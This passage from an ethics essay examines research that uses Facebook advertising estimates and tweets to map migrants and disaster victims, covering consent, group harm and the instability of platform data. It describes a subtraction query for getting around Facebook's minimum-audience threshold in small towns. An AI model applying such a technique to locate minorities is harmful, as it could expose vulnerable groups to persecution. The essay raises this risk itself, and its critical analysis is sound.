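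The overview lists technical limitations, such as cloud, patchy coverage and low car ownership, and does not discuss military or police use. Yet a map of displaced people made from car counts is as open to abuse as one made from Facebook data. Governments already use satellite images for enforcement. Weber cites a search for undeclared swimming pools in Greece that found 16,974 pools in suburbs where 324 had been reported. An army with its own reconnaissance would learn little from a civilian car count, but a militia or a poorer state might learn more, especially as the method becomes cheaper. Weber's keynote also describes a model that uses daily images in which each pixel is larger than a car. It compares two images of the same car park and estimates which is fuller, having learned from differences between days of the week.

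### Weighing misuse against missed use

Weber's pairing of misuse with "missed use" is useful because harm from using data usually has a culprit and a victim, while harm from a count that was never made may go unnoticed. The amount of harm from missed use depends on what an agency would otherwise have known. Agencies in Colombia had a register and regional estimates, but in parts of Brazil they had no comparable figures, so ignoring Facebook data would probably have done more harm there.

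Migrants bear the risks of both using the data and leaving them unused, though not always the same migrants. A Venezuelan in São Paulo may get help because a count revealed a community far from the border. Another in La Guajira, one of the poorer departments that Facebook undercounted, may have no account and lose help if an agency moves its staff to where the numbers are higher, even though everyone acted in good faith. Researchers, agencies and governments make these decisions and seldom suffer if they are wrong. Researchers also get a publication from using the data and nothing from leaving them alone, so claims that unused data would have helped people deserve some suspicion.

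Comparing which harms can be reversed does not settle the matter for either side, because the harms on both sides include deaths, such as a child who dies because a clinic opened in the wrong district or a child killed by a mob. The difference in reversibility is clearer between a count and a method. A count of displaced people goes out of date within weeks, and an agency that put its tents in the wrong place can move them. A government that takes power ten years later can still use a published method, as long as the platform's categories keep working.

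Weber could not have kept the data from other researchers or the Home Office by abstaining from this work. Facebook's estimates are free, and so is the software his team used to request them. *The potential of Facebook advertising data for understanding flows of people* applied the same source to people fleeing Ukraine, and the Home Office built its profiles with contractors.

The reply is that knowing whether to trust a number is worth more than having access to it. The Venezuelan study explains which label to query, how to correct for Facebook's reach, and where the result differs from official figures. This information is useful to a ministry that must justify a budget for raids or border patrols, but not to a mob. Publishing a validated method therefore makes bureaucratic misuse in particular easier, and that is the kind "Fortress Europe" suggests.

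A defender of publication also cannot argue only that anyone could have worked out the method. If that were true, aid agencies could have done so too, and publishing it would have brought them little benefit. The defender has to explain why agencies gain more than abusers. A plausible explanation for rich countries is that a border ministry can hire contractors, while an overstretched aid agency may depend on academics. This is much less convincing for a poor state that wants to find a minority, because its police may lack analysts too.

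Palotti and colleagues did not attempt this comparison for the Venezuelans. They called the privacy risks "relatively small" because Facebook supplied only anonymous, aggregate data, but two months later, on Doha Debates, Weber warned of harm to groups. The paper maps where Venezuelans lived within the Brazilian city of Boa Vista to show how fine a resolution Facebook allowed, down to circles with a radius of one kilometre. It also reports that UNICEF was developing campaigns against xenophobia, so the team knew that people hostile to Venezuelans might want such a map.

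## Consent and the duties of researchers who rely on platforms

None of the Venezuelans in Boa Vista had agreed to appear on the map that Palotti and colleagues published. They had accepted Facebook's terms, probably while still living in Venezuela, and nobody had asked them about research. European data protection law requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and accepting a platform's terms before a study exists does not meet that standard. According to *Privacy in Public?* (2023), the social theorist Shoshana Zuboff calls this kind of arrangement an "uncontract", because people give up their data by signing up and posting without discussing the exchange.

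### Consent when there is nobody to ask

A researcher can learn from Facebook's page for advertisers that the site has 1,100 German men in Geneva among its users, but cannot write to any of them to ask for consent. Facebook could ask them, though the researcher has no way to make it do so. Individual consent would also do little to protect a group, because a map of the members who agreed would still show where the others lived.

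Studies that rely on platform data do not necessarily go through ethics review. For *Analyzing gender inequality through large-scale Facebook advertising data* (2017), which Weber did not co-author, two research institutes agreed that the analysis needed no review, although the counts included underage users. The researchers called the risks minimal, partly because nobody could use their code to identify individuals from a threatened group. This answers concerns about individuals well, but it does not address the risk of mapping the group as a whole.

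Weber has said very little about consent. He does not discuss it in the 2018 paper, in the Doha Debates interview or on the slides of his 2022 and 2025 talks. The host of Doha Debates complained that companies profited from her data "behind my back". When she later asked Weber what worried him, he called privacy a fundamental right and turned to group harm. He comes closest to the subject on a 2022 slide, where he asks his audience, as "homework", to look up the data and advertising settings that Facebook and LinkedIn keep on them. In 2025 he described his method as "tapping into surveillance capitalism", a term Zuboff made famous. He evidently knows that people object to how platforms collect data, but he does not say whether researchers need permission to reuse it.

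His earlier work was more intrusive than counting Facebook users, because it had strangers judge particular people's bodies. For *Crowdsourcing Health Labels*, Weber and Mejova (2016) collected Twitter profiles from the American counties with the highest and lowest obesity rates. They paid online workers to judge whether the people in 1,339 profile pictures looked overweight, with five judgements for each picture. They then compared the labels with each user's hashtags and followers, and found that users labelled overweight in high-obesity counties had about 40 fewer followers than others who tweeted as much. The example pictures in the paper are blacked out, but the workers saw them uncovered. The researchers could have contacted the users through their accounts, but the paper does not mention consent.

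### Is it like a census?

Weber and colleagues' 2018 comparison with census tracts fairly describes the published numbers, since both are counts of people in an area. It is weaker as a description of how those numbers are produced.

A legislature orders a census, and the law usually limits what officials may do with the answers, whereas Facebook decides for itself what to infer about its users. People can also read the census questions and object to them before anyone has to answer, but Weber and colleagues themselves describe Facebook's data as coming from "proprietary black boxes" that outsiders cannot easily audit.

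The census's advantage over Facebook is less clear on the right to refuse. Many countries fine people who do not answer the census, while nobody has to join Facebook. But a census can let people skip a single question. In England and Wales the question on religion is voluntary, so a person can leave it blank and still be counted. Facebook could give a user who never stated her religion the label "Jewish holidays" because of what she read or liked, and she might never learn of it.

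Legal protection can also fail, as it did when German officials broke their promise about the 1939 census cards. Facebook's users have not even received a promise about how a stranger may use the counts.

### Posts from people in danger

Consent raises different problems when researchers read what individuals write. On 6 February 2023, two earthquakes struck Türkiye and Syria and killed more than 60,000 people. Within a month, a team at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, working with the United Nations Development Programme, processed over 94 million tweets and 3.6 million images. It kept about two million tweets and 627,000 images that it could link to a province or district in Türkiye. *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring*, which Weber co-wrote, describes how the team used the language model Mistral-NeMo to sort the tweets. The researchers gave the model brief instructions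 without examples and tested it on 500 randomly chosen tweets.

| Type of tweet | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of missing people | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Requests for or offers of shelter | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| General requests for help | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| All three together | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The model found nearly every report of a missing person, but almost half of the tweets it flagged were not such reports. A keyword search flagged no irrelevant tweets in this category but found only 2 percent of the real reports. The model's errors are better for rescuers, because reading an irrelevant tweet takes seconds, while overlooking a real report may lead to a death. More worryingly, the model missed 60 percent of the tweets about shelter, so a district that needed shelter could look well supplied on the team's maps. The test used only 500 tweets, so the figures for single categories may also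 depend on a few examples. Mistral-NeMo came out in 2024, so these results cannot have guided the rescue.

The article does not discuss consent. Someone who tweets her address from under a collapsed building wants strangers to act on it, so sorting her tweet for rescuers serves her purpose. This is less clear for a missing person whose name and photograph a relative has posted. The data can also be put to another use once the emergency is over. A Syrian refugee without papers may want a rescue team to know where she is sleeping, but not want the immigration police to know a year later. The collected tweets might reveal her location, though the district maps do not.

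Many users do not expect researchers to read their posts. In a 2018 survey of 368 Twitter users, presented in Gold (2024), 61 percent did not know that researchers used tweets, and 65 percent thought researchers should not do so without permission.

Mahoney, Le Louvier and Lawson (2022), in *The Ethics of Social Media Analytics in Migration Studies*, accept that researchers cannot ask thousands or millions of users for consent, and conclude that they must take every necessary precaution against harm. They cite Article 14 of the European data protection regulation as a reason why consent may be unnecessary. However, Article 14 concerns the duty to inform people, and waives that duty when informing them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A researcher who relies on it still needs a separate legal ground for using personal data, such as a task in the public interest.

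Dedecek Gertz (2023), in *Collecting migrants' Facebook posts*, shows what a careful researcher can do instead. She and a colleague used a program to copy posts from Facebook groups for Brazilians in Germany to find out how much migrants discussed education in the groups. She joined 43 groups under her real name and identified herself as a researcher. Thirty had entry forms, which she used to tell the managers about the study. The researchers quoted no posts word for word, kept the data closed, planned to destroy them after the project, and presented the finished paper to group managers. She still concedes that the study may have breached a norm, because the members had come to exchange information and had not expected to take part in research. Utrecht University's *Social media research* advises researchers to consider contacting the administrator or asking users when a group requires registration.

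These substitutes do not work for audience estimates, which have no group manager to inform and no posts to paraphrase. Yet Mahoney and colleagues argue that even anonymous, aggregated data on migration may serve purposes, such as border control, that the people who posted them neither expected nor wanted. They also cite the 2017 study by Zagheni, Weber and Gummadi as an example of profiling used to predict migration behaviour. This is partly unfair, since the study used only counts and predicted nobody's behaviour, and Mahoney and colleagues recommend aggregation to avoid profiling. But Facebook had to profile every user to produce the counts. An ethics board might well stop a university from inferring the migration history of millions of people without asking them, but the university can get the result of that inference for free through the advertising page.

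### What the platform controls

Researchers who reuse a platform's inferences also depend on their accuracy. Facebook has not disclosed how it decides that a user once lived in Venezuela. *Monitoring of the Venezuelan exodus through Facebook's advertising platform* offers only hints, from a paper by Facebook researchers, that a user's declared home town and network of friends both play a part. In 2018 Weber and colleagues assumed that Facebook would invest in accurate labels because advertisers pay for them. *Facebook Ads as a Demographic Tool to Measure the Urban-Rural Divide* (Rama, Mejova and colleagues, 2020), a study of Italy that Weber co-wrote, pointed to an opposite incentive to exaggerate how many people an advertisement can reach.

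In March 2019 Facebook changed how it labelled people who had lived in Venezuela. It counted 3.2 million of them in Latin America on 14 March and 2.4 million on 17 March. An agency that took the counts literally would have concluded that 800,000 people had left in three days. The distribution across 17 countries barely changed, so the counts could still be used to rank countries but not to estimate the total.

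Because so many people could not have moved in three days, a team that collected figures on both dates could correct the series by multiplying the later counts by 3.2/2.4, or about 1.33. If a team had collected figures only in January and June, it could not tell how much of a fall came from the new labels and how much from migration, and it could not check afterward because Facebook provides no estimates for past dates. The change came shortly after Palotti and colleagues had finished collecting their data. If it had come during collection, it might have looked like a wave of returns.

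Figures for smaller places are even less stable. Rama and colleagues repeated their queries five times, two weeks apart, in the spring of 2019. For users living abroad, Facebook gave usable figures for nearly all rural Italian municipalities in the third round and for almost none in the fifth.

People outside Facebook could also distort the counts. Palotti and colleagues saw no sign that fake accounts had affected their counts, but warned that this might change if money or political advantage came to depend on the numbers. If an agency distributed aid according to Facebook counts, a local politician would have a reason to create fake Venezuelan accounts.

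In the abstract of his talk on data collected for profit, Weber writes that his work raises the question of what the relationship between "internet giants and statistical offices" should be, but he does not answer it there. Facebook currently has no duty to warn researchers who use its advertising page before it changes a label, or to explain the change afterwards. A formal agreement with a statistical office could require Facebook to do both and to provide figures for past dates. A 2024 amendment to the European Union's law on statistics allows statistical offices to request data from private companies for official figures.

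Such agreements disadvantage everyone outside them. Weber and colleagues praised the free estimates for democratising access to data that researchers could previously get only through personal contacts at big companies. If Facebook gave estimates only to official bodies, it would keep them from a militia that wanted to count a minority, but also from an independent demographer who wanted to check a government's claims about migrants. An agreement could also bring the state closer to obtaining the profiles themselves. It would be safer for the company to keep the profiles and calculate an agreed set of tables, and for the office to publish the list of tables it had requested. People could then object to a table that counted them by religion before it was produced, much as they can object to a census question.

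### What Weber's safeguards prevent

Weber's rules for his own research are scattered across his papers and talks, and they protect against different risks. He refuses to use custom audiences, which keeps him from looking up known people and avoids the route through which earlier versions of the platform leaked personal data. His team uses only totals, so it has no file of migrants that a hacker could steal or the police could seize. These two rules are the most reliable because they don't depend on anyone's intentions.

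The rule on totals protects groups less well, and the Italian study weakened it further. Facebook would not show estimates below 1,000 users, which hid most rural municipalities. Rama and colleagues got around this by requesting the number of users in a small municipality and a larger one together, then subtracting the figure for the larger one. If a town has 4,000 users with some attribute and the town and a village together have 4,300, the village has about 300. They repeated this with five larger municipalities and took the average. The method could produce estimates as low as 100, although they discarded those below 200 as too unstable. It raised the share of rural municipalities they could cover from 19 to 55 percent.

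Rama and colleagues wanted to keep rural people from disappearing from the statistics, a clear case of preventing missed use. But the same subtraction would have helped somebody looking for a minority in the hundreds of Lebanese towns where the floor had stopped Fatehkia and colleagues. Although Rama and colleagues call it an "exclusion query", it excludes nobody, so Meta's later ban on excluding people by interest would not alone prevent it. They state that the method brings risks for vulnerable groups and minorities, that Facebook may need to restrict the interests it exposes, and that researchers must follow the established ethics rules of sociology. They still published the method and left it to readers to apply it "with caution".

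Weber's choice of partners depends much more on judgement. He told Doha Debates that his team tries to ensure that the organisations it works with "have the best intentions" towards the people it studies. This can keep him from preparing a map for a ministry that wants to deport the people on it, but it does not stop strangers from sending the same queries with the same free software. Partners can also change their aims or lose control of the data they hold. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that UNHCR had collected personal details of Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, and that Bangladesh had passed the details to Myanmar, the country the refugees had fled, without their informed consent. UNHCR replied that it had explained the purpose and asked for permission. Weber was not involved, and the data were individual records, but a refugee agency would have seemed a safer partner than most.

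Weber and colleagues want researchers to use advertising data alongside existing sources, not in place of them. A border survey could have shown that 800,000 Venezuelans had not left in March 2019, and it can reach people without a phone. If a government cancelled its household survey because Facebook data was cheaper, nobody could recalibrate the Facebook counts after the next change.

Weber appeals to moral judgement to keep people from treating a number as a decision. On a 2022 slide, he answers the claim that better data will lead to better decisions with "Maybe. But remember global warming?" Governments have had good climate data for decades. His appeal is sound, but it leaves open who should make the judgement and when a researcher should abandon a study.

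Weber also asks for more cooperation with social scientists because, he says, computer scientists "think in numbers" and social scientists "think in people". A colleague who knows the region may realise that "lived in Venezuela" includes Chileans who have come home, or that a map would put people in danger. But outside expertise does not guarantee that such problems will be noticed. Staff of UNICEF and of the Global Protection Cluster, a network of agencies that protects people in emergencies, co-wrote the Venezuelan study, which still described the privacy risks as relatively small. Weber's advice also does not give migrants themselves a say.

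Researchers also have a duty to check whom a model's errors affect, as well as how many it makes, because the errors can fall more heavily on one group. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Thomas Davidson, Debasmita Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five collections of tweets that people had labelled as hateful, abusive or harmless. One of the collections came from an earlier paper by Davidson, Weber and others. The classifiers flagged tweets in African American English as abusive substantially more often than tweets in standard American English, so a platform using them would have silenced Black users more often. Those classifiers are now obsolete, but large language models have a related bias. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues found that such models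 assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs and were more likely to suggest convicting them of crimes. The published results for the earthquake project do not separate Turkish tweets from Arabic ones, so readers cannot tell whether the model overlooked Syrians more often.

Humanitarian organisations have a more systematic standard. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, which coordinates United Nations agencies and other aid organisations, revised its *Operational Guidance on Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* in 2023. The guidance covers data about groups as well as personal data, and classes data as sensitive according to how likely and how severe the harm from exposing them would be in a particular place. A table of Rohingya by district would therefore be sensitive even if it contained no names. Weber's rules on totals and custom audiences would permit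 the table, and only his judgement would stop him from making it. The guidance also calls for an assessment of possible harm before an organisation handles data, and for agreements between organisations about what they may share. Under it, the team behind the Venezuelan study would have had to ask who might use a map of Boa Vista before publishing one. But the guidance is not binding law, and it is addressed to humanitarian organisations, so it does not apply to a ministry or a militia that uses Facebook's advertising page.
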